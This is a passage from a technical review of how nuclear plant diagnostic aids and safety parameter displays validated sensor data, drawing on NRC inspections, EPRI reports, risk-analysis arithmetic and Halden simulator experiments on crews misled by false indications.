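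The later version of the Ohio State program came close to questioning its own data. Hajek and colleagues describe a case in which a valve opens by mistake and diverts feedwater, the controller fails to compensate, and the flow sensor on the diverting line also fails. The program found the right malfunction with a confidence of 3*. Its table listed two possible sources of the misfit, the flow sensor and a level sensor on a tank. The program picked the flow sensor because it came first in the table, changed its value to match the expected pattern and ran again. The second run gave the same diagnosis without the asterisk.

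Hajek and colleagues had broken the flow sensor themselves, so the program's answer was right. But they mention no new measurement between the two runs, and the second run could hardly have contradicted the first. An operator would naturally take the missing asterisk to mean that the data had passed a check, when the program had only altered a number.

People also discard correct readings that don't fit what they expect, as they did with the thermocouples at Three Mile Island. In *A Probabilistic Model for Information Validation*, Ibargüengoytia, Vadera and Sucar recall an Airbus that lost both engines over the Atlantic in 2001 while flying from Toronto to Lisbon. The pilots doubted that their instruments were consistent and had to work out that the aircraft had lost its fuel. They glided it to a safe landing with 306 people on board.

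Hashemi, Hajek and Miller saw part of the danger and set a rule that the program must never validate one suspicious sensor with another. In their worked case, the relief valves should open when the isolation valves close, so a false "closed" indication on the relief valves seems to confirm a false "open" indication on the isolation valves. Both indications were on the suspicious list, so the program could not use either to support the other.

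The rule works only if the list is right. A sensor is listed only if its reading violates an expectation, so a sensor with a false but expected reading is left off. If the steam flow sensor had also stuck at its value from before the event, it would have agreed with the isolation valve indication, and the program could have used one false reading to confirm the other.

Healthy sensors can also end up under suspicion. Ibargüengoytia, Sucar and Vadera, in *A Probabilistic Model For Sensor Validation*, show how this happens in a simple model of a gas turbine with four measurements. Their program predicts each reading from the ones most closely related to it, so one bad sensor also spoils the predictions for its neighbours:

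| Faulty sensor | Readings that look faulty |
|---|---|
| Power output | Power output, temperature, pressure |
| Temperature | Temperature, power output, fuel |
| Pressure | Pressure, power output |
| Fuel | Fuel, temperature |

If the temperature sensor fails, three of the four readings look faulty, and the Ohio State rule would leave only the pressure reading as evidence. Ibargüengoytia and colleagues instead compare the whole set of apparent faults with the table. Each sensor's failure produces a different set, so the program can identify any single faulty sensor. It cannot always tell whether a second sensor has also failed, because the same three readings look faulty whether the temperature sensor fails alone or together with the fuel sensor. The method also assumes that every fault is large enough to detect and distorts all the related predictions.

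The Ohio State rule has another gap. It excludes suspicious sensors as evidence, but the first item in Hashemi, Hajek and Miller's list of evidence for settling a doubt is "logical conclusions drawn from diagnosis", and the doubt came from the diagnosis. Such a conclusion is safe to use only if the program reached it without relying on the doubted reading or on the expectation it violated.

They also considered marking a rejected reading as unknown instead of replacing it, but chose replacement because it was easier to program. They argued that both methods must give the same diagnosis, because a real plant can be in only one state at a time. But the diagnosis depends on the numbers in the database. A wrong replacement can lead the program to choose the wrong malfunction when an unknown value might have left two equally plausible.

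### Are common-cause failures "no longer problems"?

Hashemi, Hajek and Miller claim that common-cause failures and drifting instruments are "no longer problems" for their method, because it compares different kinds of sensors. This is partly true, because an error shared by sensors of the same kind can still conflict with other kinds of measurement. Chandrasekaran and Punch say more cautiously that using different kinds of sensors minimizes some common faults.

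But losing a shared power supply can make many kinds of sensors give false readings at once, as happened at Crystal River. Some of those false readings contradicted each other, so the Ohio State program would probably have flagged many of them. It would then have had few unsuspected readings left to check the others against.

Data that stop updating are a worse problem because they can keep the program from starting a diagnosis at all. In the worked case, two indications stayed as they were before the event. If the link to the plant computer had frozen just before the event, every reading would have stayed the same. The readings would have been consistent with each other and with a healthy plant, so none would have violated an expectation.

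The claim about drift is also too strong. The tables use labels such as "normal" and "high", so a slow drift has no effect until it moves a reading into the wrong category. If "high" starts at 35°C and a pool thermometer reads 2 degrees low, the program will label the pool normal until the water reaches 37°C.

A model of structure and function can handle a shared power supply better if it includes the supply, because one failed component then explains all the false readings. If the supply is left out, one of Scarl's shortcuts becomes dangerous. A program that assumes only one fault at a time may conclude that two sensors are working when both give unexpected readings, since one broken sensor could not explain the other's reading. At Crystal River, this shortcut would have led the program to treat the false readings as correct.

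### Tests on chosen cases

All these programs were prototypes, and their designers demonstrated them on cases they had selected. Hashemi, Hajek and Miller report one scenario in detail but do not say how many others they tried, how often the program rejected a good reading, or what happened when the backup evidence was also wrong.

Hajek and colleagues ran malfunctions on the Perry plant's training simulator, which was a better source of data than an expert's memory, and used the recorded readings to write the expectations for each node. They then ran the expert system to refine the expectations and develop the tables for ambiguous sensor data. They do not describe reserving any malfunctions for a final test, so a correct diagnosis may show only that the program could recognize the cases used to build it.

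The group later combined diagnosis with plant monitoring and emergency procedures. In *An Integrated Operator Advisor System For Plant Monitoring, Procedure Management, and Diagnosis*, Bhatnagar, Miller and colleagues (1990) say that the combined system could identify threats to safety as well as abnormal events listed in advance. Watching for threats to safety gives some protection against an unlisted event, because a crew can restore cooling without knowing what has failed. Checking sensors by expectation gives no such protection, because if an unlisted event resembles a listed one closely enough to establish the listed event's node, the program will apply the wrong expectations and may flag as suspicious the accurate readings that show the difference.

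## Did the aids installed in plants check their inputs?

The Ohio State programs were prototypes. Evidence about aids meant for daily use comes mainly from a survey of their designers and from inspections the NRC made once displays were running in control rooms.

### Twelve aids in 1984

For their 1984 review of twelve computer aids, Rouse and colleagues sent developers a questionnaire that included an item on input data. It asked how the system verified incoming data and how that verification could itself fail. The answers, condensed from the data sheet for each aid, were these:

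| Aid | Developer | Checks on incoming data | State of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | Atomic Energy of Canada | Irrational values, like sensors, calculated values, averaging over time | Concept |
| DASS III | Electric Power Research Institute | "Same as SPDS" | Laboratory development |
| DCS | General Electric | Range limits, broken thermocouples, tests of its own electronics | Installed at plants awaiting licences |
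| DMA | Savannah River Laboratory | In software, no details | Under test at one reactor |
| ESSS | Ebasco | Redundant sensors, extra calculations, periodic tests | Seeking a first customer |
| HALO | Halden Project, Norway | Limits, range, consistency, majority vote | Small prototype |
| MIDAS | Hanford | Not specified | In use at a test reactor |
| ODDS | Idaho National Engineering Laboratory | A separate checking program, not yet connected | In use at a test reactor |
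| PIE | General Atomic | None indicated | Prototype on a simulation |
| PPS | Hanford | Not specified | Laboratory development |
| SAS | Wisconsin Electric and other utilities | Like sensors, limits, rates of change, temperature against pressure | Installation and test |
| STAR | GRS, Germany | Majority vote, filtering, predicted values, consistency between different measurements | Operational |

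Five of the twelve developers described some way of comparing sensors. Most of those five also planned to compare different kinds of measurement (analytic redundancy). But the most thorough plans were often for aids that existed only on paper or in a laboratory.

Rouse and colleagues count three aids as working at power plants and two at simulators. They do not name the three, but MIDAS, ODDS and STAR fit best. MIDAS helped operators decide which equipment they could release for maintenance, so it depended less on live readings than the others. ODDS had been in use at the LOFT reactor since February 1980. Its developers had written a program to rate the quality of the data but had not connected it. STAR had elaborate checks and ran at Grafenrheinfeld, a large German plant, but its developers kept it out of the control room during the trial to avoid influencing the operators. On this evidence,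 none of the three was giving control room crews sensor readings that a program had checked.

General Electric's display system checked its inputs, but a bad reading could still mislead the operator. The system tested each reading against the limits of the sensor and the converter, and it looked for broken thermocouple circuits. When a reading failed, the system kept the last good value and displayed it in white instead of the usual yellow for normal readings or red for abnormal ones. Process limits were also marked in white. An operator who missed the change from yellow would see a plausible number that no longer followed the plant. A dead channel resting at mid-scale, as at Crystal River, would have passed the range test and stayed yellow.

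No data sheet describes how the checking could fail, although the questionnaire included that question. A majority vote fails when most of the sensors are wrong, and a range check misses a wrong reading at mid-scale, so the developers of HALO and STAR could have reported at least those weaknesses. Most designers instead relied on the crew to compare the aid with the ordinary control panels. That works for an error inside the aid's computer, but less well when a bad transmitter feeds both the aid and the panel, because the two will agree.

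Blank answers in the survey are weak evidence, because a busy developer may have skipped the question. Rouse and colleagues concede that their essay questions demanded too much effort and that the results were often shallow.

### What the NRC asked for

In December 1982 the NRC condensed its guidance on the safety parameter display into a short set of principles. The display had to let the crew judge control of the nuclear reaction, cooling of the core, integrity of the coolant system, radioactivity, and conditions in the containment building. It did not have to meet the standards for safety equipment, so a single failure could disable it, and utilities could install it without prior approval. The NRC wanted the displays quickly and chose to inspect them afterwards.

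The NRC's *Human Factors Review Guidelines for the Safety Parameter Display System (SPDS)* (1984) gave its reviewers more detail on data quality. The guidelines suggested using analytic redundancy, with documented and validated equations, as well as comparing redundant sensors. Designers were to identify the conditions under which an equation no longer held, such as the start of boiling in a pressurized water reactor.

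The guidelines also classed readings as validated, invalid, or unvalidated, and called for the screen to distinguish them where practicable. Unvalidated readings, which no check had confirmed or rejected, could stay on the screen because a trained operator might still find them useful. This would have suited the core thermocouple readings at Three Mile Island.

The guidelines suggested detecting a frozen display with a clock in a corner of the screen that advanced only while the system was working properly. This simple check is effective when the computer has stopped, but it can't detect a single reading that has frozen while the rest of the screen keeps updating.

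### Validation software for Millstone

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) tried to give utilities ready-made software for validating sensor signals, with the reactor designer Babcock & Wilcox as its contractor. EPRI's *Validation and integration of critical PWR signals for safety parameter display systems* (1986) describes the project when it was partly complete. The host plant was Millstone 2 in Connecticut, and the engineers planned to analyse a second plant, Zion in Illinois, to check whether the software was general enough.

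The engineers worked backwards from the display, listing the safety functions that needed validated data, then the variables that defined each function, then the sensors that measured each variable. If a variable had enough sensors, the software could compare them. Otherwise, the engineers would need a physical relationship of the kind tested at MIT. In 1986 they had preliminary procedures for the redundant sensors, but the modules based on complex physical relationships were still conceptual designs.

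A year later, EPRI's *Validation of critical signals for the safety parameter display system* (1987) reported designs and software for 15 variables serving six safety functions. The designs covered two reactors, Millstone 2 (Combustion Engineering) and Millstone 3 (Westinghouse). The engineers tested the software without connecting it to a running plant. They fed it recorded sensor data, accidents simulated with the RETRAN program, and artificial data that forced it through each branch of its logic.

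Each kind of test data makes up for a weakness in another. Recordings contain real noise and calibration errors but usually few failures. Simulations can supply data for severe accidents, but only as their equations describe them. Artificial data can reach branches of the program that neither recordings nor simulations would trigger. But off-line tests leave out the wiring between the sensors and the plant computer, as well as the computer's other work.

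It is less clear what ran in a plant. Deutsch, Deyst and colleagues (1985), in *Epri-Sponsored Demonstration of Signal Validation at BWR and PWR Nuclear Stations*, described demonstrations at operating stations as "under development". The 1987 results were still off-line. EPRI had therefore shown that the software behaved as designed on prepared data, but not that it helped a crew.

*Final Verification and Validation Report on TMI-1 Safety Parameter Display System* (Byoun, Heil and Olaf, 1985) describes an independent review of the display software for Unit 1, the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island. The review covered five programs that assessed safety functions and nine that drew the displays, and the software passed all 34 tests. It excluded the existing plant computer and its data collection. It also excluded 22 signals that the utility had added for reactor building temperature, emergency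 injection flow and radiation, because staff tested those under separate procedures. The software could therefore have passed all 34 tests even if a sensor had been wrongly connected.

The reviewers found that some other programs on the plant computer had priority over the safety display, so the display might respond slowly if they all ran at once. Testing the sensors would not reveal this problem. The designers decided that their timing requirements were adequate for a system that was not safety equipment, and the issue stayed unresolved. Computers of this kind are busiest just after a reactor shuts down, when alarms arrive together and more people call up data. A similar overload delayed the alarm printer in 1979.

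### What the inspectors found

While reviewing plants under construction, NRC staff found serious technical problems with the displays, so they visited six operating reactors between July and November 1985. Three of the six displays were highly unreliable, showed inaccurate information and could easily mislead operators. Some were in this state as long as two years after the utility had declared them operational. The NRC warned the industry in February 1986.

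A later, larger review, *A Status Report Regarding Industry Implementation of Safety Parameter Display Systems* (Lapinsky, Eckenrode and colleagues, 1989), summarised the staff's findings on 57 nuclear units, most of them from the same few years. Only 12 had a display that the staff considered adequately reliable. Nine displayed inaccurate information that could mislead operators, and about 30 percent of the systems locked up frequently.

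A display counted as reliable if it gave the same result under the same conditions and that result was correct and believable. The staff judged this by the computer's availability, the errors and false alarms they saw during an audit, and what operators told them. They gave the last two more weight and rejected no display on one measure alone. Some of the other 45 displays had crashed too often and others had lost the operators' confidence, so the 45 did not necessarily all lack input checks.

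All the reliable systems checked their inputs. At a minimum, they compared redundant sensors and tested each reading against its range. Most also used other checks, such as logic that required several signals to coincide or limits that shifted when the plant changed its mode of operation. Lapinsky and colleagues list EPRI's validation reports in their bibliography, but the methods they describe at these plants do not include calculating a value from a physical model. The best displays of the late 1980s therefore seem to have relied on simple checks that were implemented well.

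Some of the other displays had no validation. Operators still had to work out which readings to believe, and the doubtful readings now appeared on a computer screen as well as on the panel.

### An average that hides a failure

An average of unchecked readings can be worse than the separate readings. Lapinsky and colleagues describe a pressurized water reactor with three pressure transmitters, one of them failed high. The true pressure would have to drop below 1,100 psi before the average indicated a concern.

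They do not state the transmitters' range or the alarm limit. Suppose that the scale runs from 0 to 3,000 psi, that the failed transmitter sits at the top of it, and that the display raises an alarm when the average falls below 1,730 psi. If the true pressure is P, the screen shows

(3,000 + 2P) ÷ 3.

At a normal pressure of 2,250 psi, the average is 2,500 psi, which is high but within the scale's range. The average falls to 1,730 psi only when P has fallen to 1,095 psi, close to the published figure. With three working transmitters, the display would have raised the alarm at a pressure 635 psi higher.

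The delay matters because the coolant could start to boil before the alarm. If the hot leg were at 600°F, boiling would start at about 1,530 psi, while the screen would show 2,020 psi, only a little below normal. The alarm point depends on the assumed scale. With a top reading of 2,500 psi and the same limit, the alarm would come earlier, at 1,345 psi, but still after boiling had started in this example.

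Nearly any check would have prevented this. The median of the three readings would have followed the true pressure, and comparing the readings in pairs would have rejected the transmitter at 3,000 psi. A range check would also have worked if it treated a reading at the very end of the scale as suspect, but not if it checked only the average, because 2,500 psi is a possible reading.

The NRC staff described a better method for four pressure sensors on a reactor. The program checks that each reading is within range, averages those that pass, rejects any that are too far from the average, and averages the rest. The staff expressed the permitted distance as a "predetermined standard deviation", which must be chosen carefully. Suppose three sensors read 1,000 psi and one reads 1,400. The average is 1,100, so the good readings are 100 away from it and the bad one is 300 away. A fixed limit of 150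 rejects only the bad reading, but a limit of 80 rejects all four. If the program instead calculated the standard deviation from these four readings, it would get 200, and a limit of two standard deviations would keep the bad reading. With only four sensors, a limit of two calculated standard deviations can never reject a reading, because a larger error also increases the standard deviation. Comparing the sensors in pairs avoids this problem.

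### Wrong displays from working sensors

Many of the faults that Lapinsky and colleagues describe arose in the wiring, settings or programs between the sensor and the screen, rather than from a failed sensor.

| What the screen showed | Cause | Failed sensor? |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure too high | Average included a failed transmitter | Yes |
| Emergency flow negative or "invalid" | Zero limit too strict for normal electrical drift | No |
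| Open valve shown as shut | Computer misread the voltage at which the signal changes state | No |
| False alarm for pressure in the containment | Wide-range instrument used with a very low alarm limit | No |
| Readings that fluctuated wildly | Stray currents in the signal wiring | No |
| Wrong water level | Average of instruments calibrated for different water temperatures | No |
| Leak alarm always lit | Program ignored normal losses of coolant | No |

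The zero limit is a case of a validator rejecting good data. In normal operation, the emergency pumps stand idle and their flow should read zero. But electronics drift a little, so the signal for zero is never exactly fixed. If 4 milliamperes stands for zero and 20 for 1,000 gallons a minute, a current of 3.98 milliamperes gives

(3.98 − 4) ÷ 16 × 1,000 = −1.25 gallons a minute.

A program that rejects every reading below zero will mark this healthy channel as invalid, possibly for months. Some designers solved this by lowering the limit slightly and treating small negative readings as zero. With a limit of −10 gallons a minute, the drifting channel passes, but a channel that has lost power and carries no current reads −250 and still fails. The strict limit had no benefit, and it put false warnings on the instruments that a crew would need in an emergency.

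The containment alarm went wrong because the computer and the ordinary alarm used instruments with different scales. The ordinary alarm's instrument covered −5 to +10 psi, and the computer's covered −5 to +60 psi with the same change in voltage. An electrical disturbance equivalent to 0.5 psi on the narrow scale was therefore equivalent to more than 2 psi on the wide one. Since the alarm limit was between 1 and 2.5 psi, ordinary noise could set off the alarm. Both instruments were working within their accuracy, but the designer had relied on the wide-range one for precision it did not have.

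Other programs combined correct readings in a way that defeated their purpose. One was meant to warn when cold water might crack a pressurized reactor vessel. The danger depends on the coldest of the four coolant loops, but the program used their average. If three loops are at 540°F and the fourth has dropped to 300°F, the average is 480°F, and the threatened part of the vessel is 180 degrees colder than the temperature the program uses. Even a perfect sensor check would miss this error, because all four readings are correct.

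The permanent leak alarm came from an incomplete water balance. The program compared the water that pumps added to the coolant circuit with the water drained through the normal outlet, and attributed the difference to a leak. It ignored the water that went to the coolant pump seals and the small leaks that every plant has. In an invented example, if pumps add 80 gallons a minute and 68 drain through the normal outlet, a program with a 10-gallon limit reports an accident throughout normal operation. Subtracting the expected 12 gallons would prevent the false alarm.

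Another alarm was meant to show that a reactor had failed to shut down when it should have. Some programs took no signal from the protection system, so they could not detect a demand for shutdown. They raised the alarm whenever power was above about 3 to 5 percent, so it was lit nearly all the time in a working power station. The alarm would have been correct after a real failure, but operators would already have seen it lit for months.

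Readings that were correct when the computer collected them could also mislead because of timing. A display might refresh a reading every few seconds while the computer sampled the sensor only once a minute, so a changing value looked steady. Several systems took a single snapshot of the plant when a user asked for one, and an operator could mistake an old screen for a new one.

### Marking bad data, and removing it

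Most of the displays marked bad readings with colours, flashing, extra symbols or a row of asterisks in place of the number. Some used the same cue for readings that had failed their check and readings that had crossed an alarm limit, although the crew needs to look at another instrument in the first case and at the plant in the second.

Poor training could also lead users to misread a clear code. At one plant, a main user of the display thought a certain colour meant that there were too few valid inputs to assess a safety function, when it actually meant that the function was in jeopardy. In an accident, that person might have mistaken the display's most serious warning for an instrument problem.

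Several systems let a user replace a live reading with a typed value. This is useful when, for instance, a technician has disconnected a sensor for testing. The NRC staff accepted it if the screen marked the typed value and the utility restricted who could enter one. But some systems did not mark typed values and let anyone enter them from any terminal connected to the computer, in some cases from a company office miles from the plant. A typed value is consistent, free of noise and within its limits, so it would pass most automatic checks more easily than a real measurement. The program must therefore record where each value came from.

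At some plants, staff could take a failed sensor out of service with a short approval form and a few keystrokes. At others, programmers had to shut down the whole system and rewrite its code, or order new computer chips. That could take months, and until then the display kept using data that everyone responsible knew was wrong.

### How operators came to distrust the display

At the plants with reliable systems, operators generally used the display every day and told the NRC staff that it was at least as dependable as any other instrument in the control room. At several other plants, operators had been told not to use it. Where the staff found false information, they told the utility to switch the system off.

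Lapinsky and colleagues explain that an operator who doubts a number on the display looks for it elsewhere. If this happens often, consulting the display only adds to the work of gathering data, and the operator stops using it. Installing an unfinished system reduced confidence further, because crews first used it when its faults were worst. At the six plants visited in 1985, poor opinions of the display had in some cases spread to supervisors and managers, and many operators had taken no part in its design.

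The distrust was reasonable, but a crew that ignores a display because its flow readings are always "invalid" also ignores the pressure reading beside them, which may be good. Later repairs do not restore confidence by themselves, because operators have to use the display again to discover that it has improved.

Operators could also trust a display too much. One system did not activate its main safety alarms until the reactor had shut down. The operators did not know this, and because they had never seen a false alarm during normal operation, they concluded that the system was very reliable.

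The NRC staff worried about this kind of reliance and advised that operators should not act on the display alone. Following this advice limits the harm from a false reading, but it also limits how much time a correct display can save. Risk analysts tried to quantify how likely an operator is to follow wrong advice from an aid.

### What the review could not measure

The 57 reviews covered equipment, documents and training. They did not measure whether crews handled accidents better with a good display than with a bad one or none, so they cannot show how much harm the nine inaccurate displays would have done. Lapinsky and colleagues also did not count how many false readings came from sensors and how many from software. Their examples suggest that software and settings caused a large share, but inspectors who compare a screen with the panel beside it can readily find such faults, while they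 would miss a bad transmitter that feeds both.

Plants that tested their display software thoroughly while designing it usually had fewer faults. This too is an observation and not a measured effect, since those plants may also have had more money, better staff or a newer computer. The sample also came early in the industry's adoption of these displays. The staff estimated that about three-quarters of all plants still lacked a fully operational display more than five years after the NRC had called for prompt installation.

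An NRC-sponsored simulator experiment compared the ordinary control panel alone with the panel plus each of several graphic displays. It used six types of plant disturbance and recorded how far the variables behind the threatened safety functions strayed from their proper values. To measure how input checks affect operation, an experimenter would have to run the same disturbances with a false reading on the screen, once with the check working and once without it.

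## How did risk analysts treat aids fed with false data?

Analysts use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how often a plant will suffer a serious accident, such as core damage. They start from an event that disrupts the plant, draw a tree of what could then work or fail, and multiply the frequency of the event by the probabilities along each branch. If a pipe leaks once in 100 years, the pump that should respond fails once in 1,000 demands, and the crew fails to start a backup once in 10, that branch leads to core damage once in a million years. The crew's failure rate comes from human reliability analysis, in which the analyst defines a task, such as closing a valve within five minutes, and estimates the chance of failure from the time available, the training, the procedures, and the clarity of the instruments.

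In this calculation, a diagnostic aid affects risk through the crew's actions. If the aid is out of service, the crew still has the ordinary instruments and procedures, but an aid running on false data can lead them to skip an action they would otherwise have taken.

### Where false data went in the calculations

After the Crystal River event, an NRC task force examined how sensitive the Babcock & Wilcox plants were to failures of their instruments and automatic controls. Its report, *Transient Response of Babcock & Wilcox-Designed Reactors* (1980), estimated how much each of its recommendations would reduce risk, although the schedule of about two weeks ruled out detailed analysis. The task force considered failed instruments as a cause of such upsets. False data can also do harm later, when people or programs use them to diagnose an upset. To count that harm, an analyst needs another branch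 in the tree where the crew decides what to do.

The evaluation method that Rouse and colleagues proposed for decision aids in 1984 has no branch for false data. Their criteria were compliance with regulations, ease of operation, maintenance, support for training, and documentation. An evaluator who follows the method lists the training and displays operators would need and judges whether they can understand the aid's messages, which they can do even when the messages are false.

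The human reliability methods of the 1980s treated false readings as part of the general chance of misdiagnosis. The NRC's report *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) describes one of them, ASEP, a simplified version of the earlier THERP method. The analyst divides the available time into time for diagnosis and time for action, reads the probability of a failed diagnosis off a curve, and adjusts it for a few factors. A misleading gauge can affect the result only through those adjustments or through the estimate of how long the diagnosis will take. ASEP also lets the analyst leave diagnosis out. Two teams did so for a simulated accident because they assumed that a crew already following its emergency procedures had nothing left to diagnose, which meant that a false reading would have no effect on the result.

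Neither ASEP nor the 1984 evaluation method, then, gave corrupted input to an aid a failure mode of its own. An analyst could still have counted it as one more way for the aid to be unavailable, but that understates the harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that crews misjudge an emergency 5 percent of the time without an aid, 2 percent with a working one and 50 percent when the aid gives wrong advice. The aid is out of service in 1 percent of emergencies and gives wrong advice in another 1 percent. Counting both as outages gives

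0.98 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.0206,

while counting them separately gives

0.98 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.0251.

The difference is about a fifth of the total. It also changes what the designer should fix, because in this example a misjudgment in an emergency is ten times as likely when the aid gives wrong advice as when there is no aid.

### From a false input to a wrong action

Wrong advice does harm only if an input is corrupt, validation fails to detect it, the program produces a wrong result from it, and the crew acts on that result. The values below are invented and apply to one cause of corruption, such as a drifting transmitter.

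| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| An input is corrupt when the emergency begins | 0.01 |
| No check flags it | 0.1 |
| The advice is wrong as a result | 0.5 |
| The crew follows the advice | 0.2 |

Multiplying them gives

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.0001,

or one wrong action in 10,000 emergencies. The analyst repeats the calculation for other causes, such as a frozen data link or a wrong scale factor, and adds up the results.

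If crews without an aid misjudge one emergency in 100, one extra misjudgment in 10,000 emergencies hardly matters. An analyst could use this calculation to defend leaving corrupted inputs out of a risk study, provided that the four numbers are independent.

### When the crew's gauges share the aid's sensors

The figure of 0.2 assumes that the crew compares the advice with the control panel and usually notices a conflict. But if one bad transmitter feeds both the panel and the aid, the crew's check seems to confirm the advice. With a probability of 0.9 that such a crew follows it, the result becomes

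0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.00045,

which is four and a half times as high, although nothing about the aid has changed.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives an exact result if each probability is conditional on the steps before it. The analyst needs the chance that the checks miss an input *given that it is corrupt*, and the chance that the crew follows the advice *given that the input was corrupt, the checks missed it and the advice was wrong*. The result is unreliable when the analyst takes each number from a separate record, such as the sensor's maintenance history, the validator's test results or a survey of how often operators accept advice. Those averages mix easy cases with hard ones, and the faults that get past the validator also tend to deceive the crew.

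Another invented example shows the size of the error. In it, nine-tenths of corrupt inputs come from single sensors, and the rest come from shared failures, such as a lost power supply, that affect several sensors and the panel together.

| | Single-sensor faults | Shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| Share of corrupt inputs | 90% | 10% |
| Chance that no check flags them | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Chance that the crew follows wrong advice | 0.2 | 0.9 |

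The average chance that no check flags a corrupt input is still 0.1, and the average chance that the crew follows the advice is 0.27. Multiplying the averages gives 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.27 = 0.000135. Calculating the risk from each kind of fault separately and adding the results gives 0.000045 + 0.000248, or about 0.00029, which is more than twice as much. Shared failures make up a tenth of the corrupt inputs but account for about 85 percent of the risk.

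The chance of corruption can also depend on the emergency. Heat, steam or a failing electrical supply may start the accident and damage the instruments as well. If an accident of this kind corrupts shared inputs one time in ten, the result is

0.1 × 0.55 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.025,

or one wrong action in 40 such accidents. That exceeds the one misjudgment in 100 that the aid was supposed to reduce.

Trust also links the steps. Operators who have seen an aid give good advice for years have good reason to follow it, so better validation makes an undetected fault less likely but makes the crew more likely to act on the bad advice when one occurs. Risk still falls if the validator improves by more than the crew's vigilance declines, but an analyst who holds the crew's figure at 0.2 will overstate the benefit.

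### Analysts begin to look for misleading readings

Later methods treated false indications more explicitly. ATHEANA (A Technique for Human Event Analysis), an NRC method, is based on the error-forcing context, a combination of plant conditions and working conditions in which a competent crew is likely to do the wrong thing. The analyst starts with a harmful action, such as switching off a pump that the core needs, and works back to circumstances that would make it look sensible, such as a false level reading. The method suits shared failures because the analyst considers the whole situation rather than multiplying separate error rates. Its weakness is that it can miss situations the analyst doesn't think of.

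Fire analysts have a more concrete version of the problem because one fire can damage the cables of many instruments. The fire guidelines in NUREG-1921, which the NRC and EPRI published in 2012, therefore have analysts consider both what operators might fail to do and what they might wrongly do in response to false indications. For example, if a level transmitter sends 8 milliamperes on a scale from 4 to 20, the gauge reads 25 percent. If damaged insulation lets another 4 milliamperes through, the gauge reads 50 percent, which is also a plausible level. Analysts can use drawings of the cable routes to find which readings one fire could falsify together, which they could not learn from a general failure rate for transmitters.

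### Fourteen crews at Halden

None of this establishes how often real crews act on false readings. The best figures come from the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, where fourteen crews of licensed operators from one plant worked through simulated emergencies while analysts elsewhere predicted how they would do. Each crew ran an easier and a harder version of two accidents. According to the NRC, the results for the tasks with missing or false indications were these:

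| What was wrong with the indications | Task | Failures with sound indications | Failures with bad ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| No radiation readings after a tube rupture | Isolate the leaking steam generator in time | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Leaking relief valve shown as closed | Order the backup valve closed within five minutes | 0 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Two of three level gauges reading too high | Start emergency cooling before the steam generators boil dry | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

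In a tube rupture, radioactive water from the reactor leaks through a broken tube into the steam circuit, so radiation alarms are normally the clearest sign. In the harder version, a steam pipe broke at almost the same moment, and the experimenters disabled the remaining radiation readings. One step in the emergency procedure sends the crew to the tube rupture instructions if radiation is high. Radiation appeared normal, so most crews had to infer the rupture from the rising water level in one steam generator. All fourteen crews eventually succeeded, but seven took longer than the 25 minutes allowed. With the alarms working, only one crew exceeded a stricter limit of 20 minutes. The broken steam pipe explains some of the difference, but the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of the missing alarms.

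The relief valve provides the cleanest comparison. Late in the same exercise, the crews opened the valve to lower the pressure and then closed it, but the simulator left it about 6 percent open. The control room display showed "open" to seven crews, and all of them promptly closed the block valve behind the relief valve. It showed "closed" to the other seven, as at Three Mile Island, and none of them closed the block valve within five minutes. If the display had made no difference, the chance that all seven failures would fall in the group shown "closed" would be 1 in 3,432.

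Five minutes is a short time, however. The next step in the procedure was to check that the reactor's pressure was rising. For most of these crews it was, so their first check agreed with the false indication. Clearer signs of the leak would have appeared later. The result is good evidence that a false indication delays a crew, but it does not show that the crew would have believed the display indefinitely. Failure is also not certain, because a true failure rate as low as 65 percent would produce seven failures out of seven one time in twenty.

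### Two gauges against one

In the loss-of-feedwater exercise, the steam generators received no water and were boiling dry. The written rule required crews to switch to "bleed and feed" when the level in two of the three steam generators dropped below 12 percent. In bleed and feed, crews open the relief valves and pump water through the reactor itself. One gauge stuck at 16 percent. Another read 14 points too high, so it showed 14 percent when its steam generator was empty. Only the third gauge was right, so the crews would never have seen two readings below 12 percent.

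The two-out-of-three rule failed because the false readings were in the majority. Comparing levels across the three steam generators would not have helped, because they can hold different amounts of water. The best clue was that the level held at 16 percent, which is physically impossible in a steam generator that is boiling and receiving no water. A program with a simple mass balance could have checked for this. The operators could have checked for it themselves only by watching the trend as well as the current value.

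Of the ten crews that the researchers could analyse, three started bleed and feed in time. Two of these had unintentionally raised the reactor's pressure, which triggered a different rule. Only one crew worked out that the gauges were wrong, after its reactor operator noticed the odd levels and persuaded the shift supervisor. In another crew, the operators suspected the gauges but the supervisor disagreed, and the crew started bleed and feed seven minutes after the steam generators had emptied. Two crews had the trends on their screens and still missed the fault. All seven late crews acted within the further 25 minutes that the analysts allowed before core damage, one of them a minute before the limit.

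Besides the false gauges, the crews had to deal with a half-working pump, which led them to spend their effort on restoring the normal water supply. The NRC could not determine which of the two problems hurt them more. Each crew also had only three people, fewer than at their own plant, and lacked the operator who would have handled that side of the plant, so a full crew might have done better.

### What the analysts predicted

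A method that makes little allowance for false indications can greatly underestimate the chance of failure. One team using ASEP estimated a failure probability of 0.025 for the relief valve task when the valve was shown as closed. If that had been right, the seven failures in seven attempts would have had a probability of about six in a trillion. The team had assumed that crews following their procedures needed no diagnosis, so it hardly distinguished crews that saw "closed" from those that saw "open".

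Like ASEP, many of the methods set the failure probability too low for the hardest tasks in both accidents, and the NRC considered the error fairly systematic. Most teams did expect trouble with the false level gauges, though, predicting a failure probability above 0.1. Collectively, the teams also recognised which tasks in the tube rupture were the most difficult, but they disagreed far more about the probabilities. Even without the highest and lowest estimates, predictions for the same tube rupture task differed by up to a factor of 100.

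Simulator runs cannot establish the small probabilities in a risk study. When none of the fourteen crews failed a task, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01 to 13 percent. The Halden figures are therefore most useful for cases that analysts were inclined to treat as rare, in which a bad indication caused at least half the crews to fail a task that nearly all could otherwise do. Because the figures concern instruments rather than advice from a program, they support a high probability for the last step in the chain only by analogy.

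### The same leak with more time

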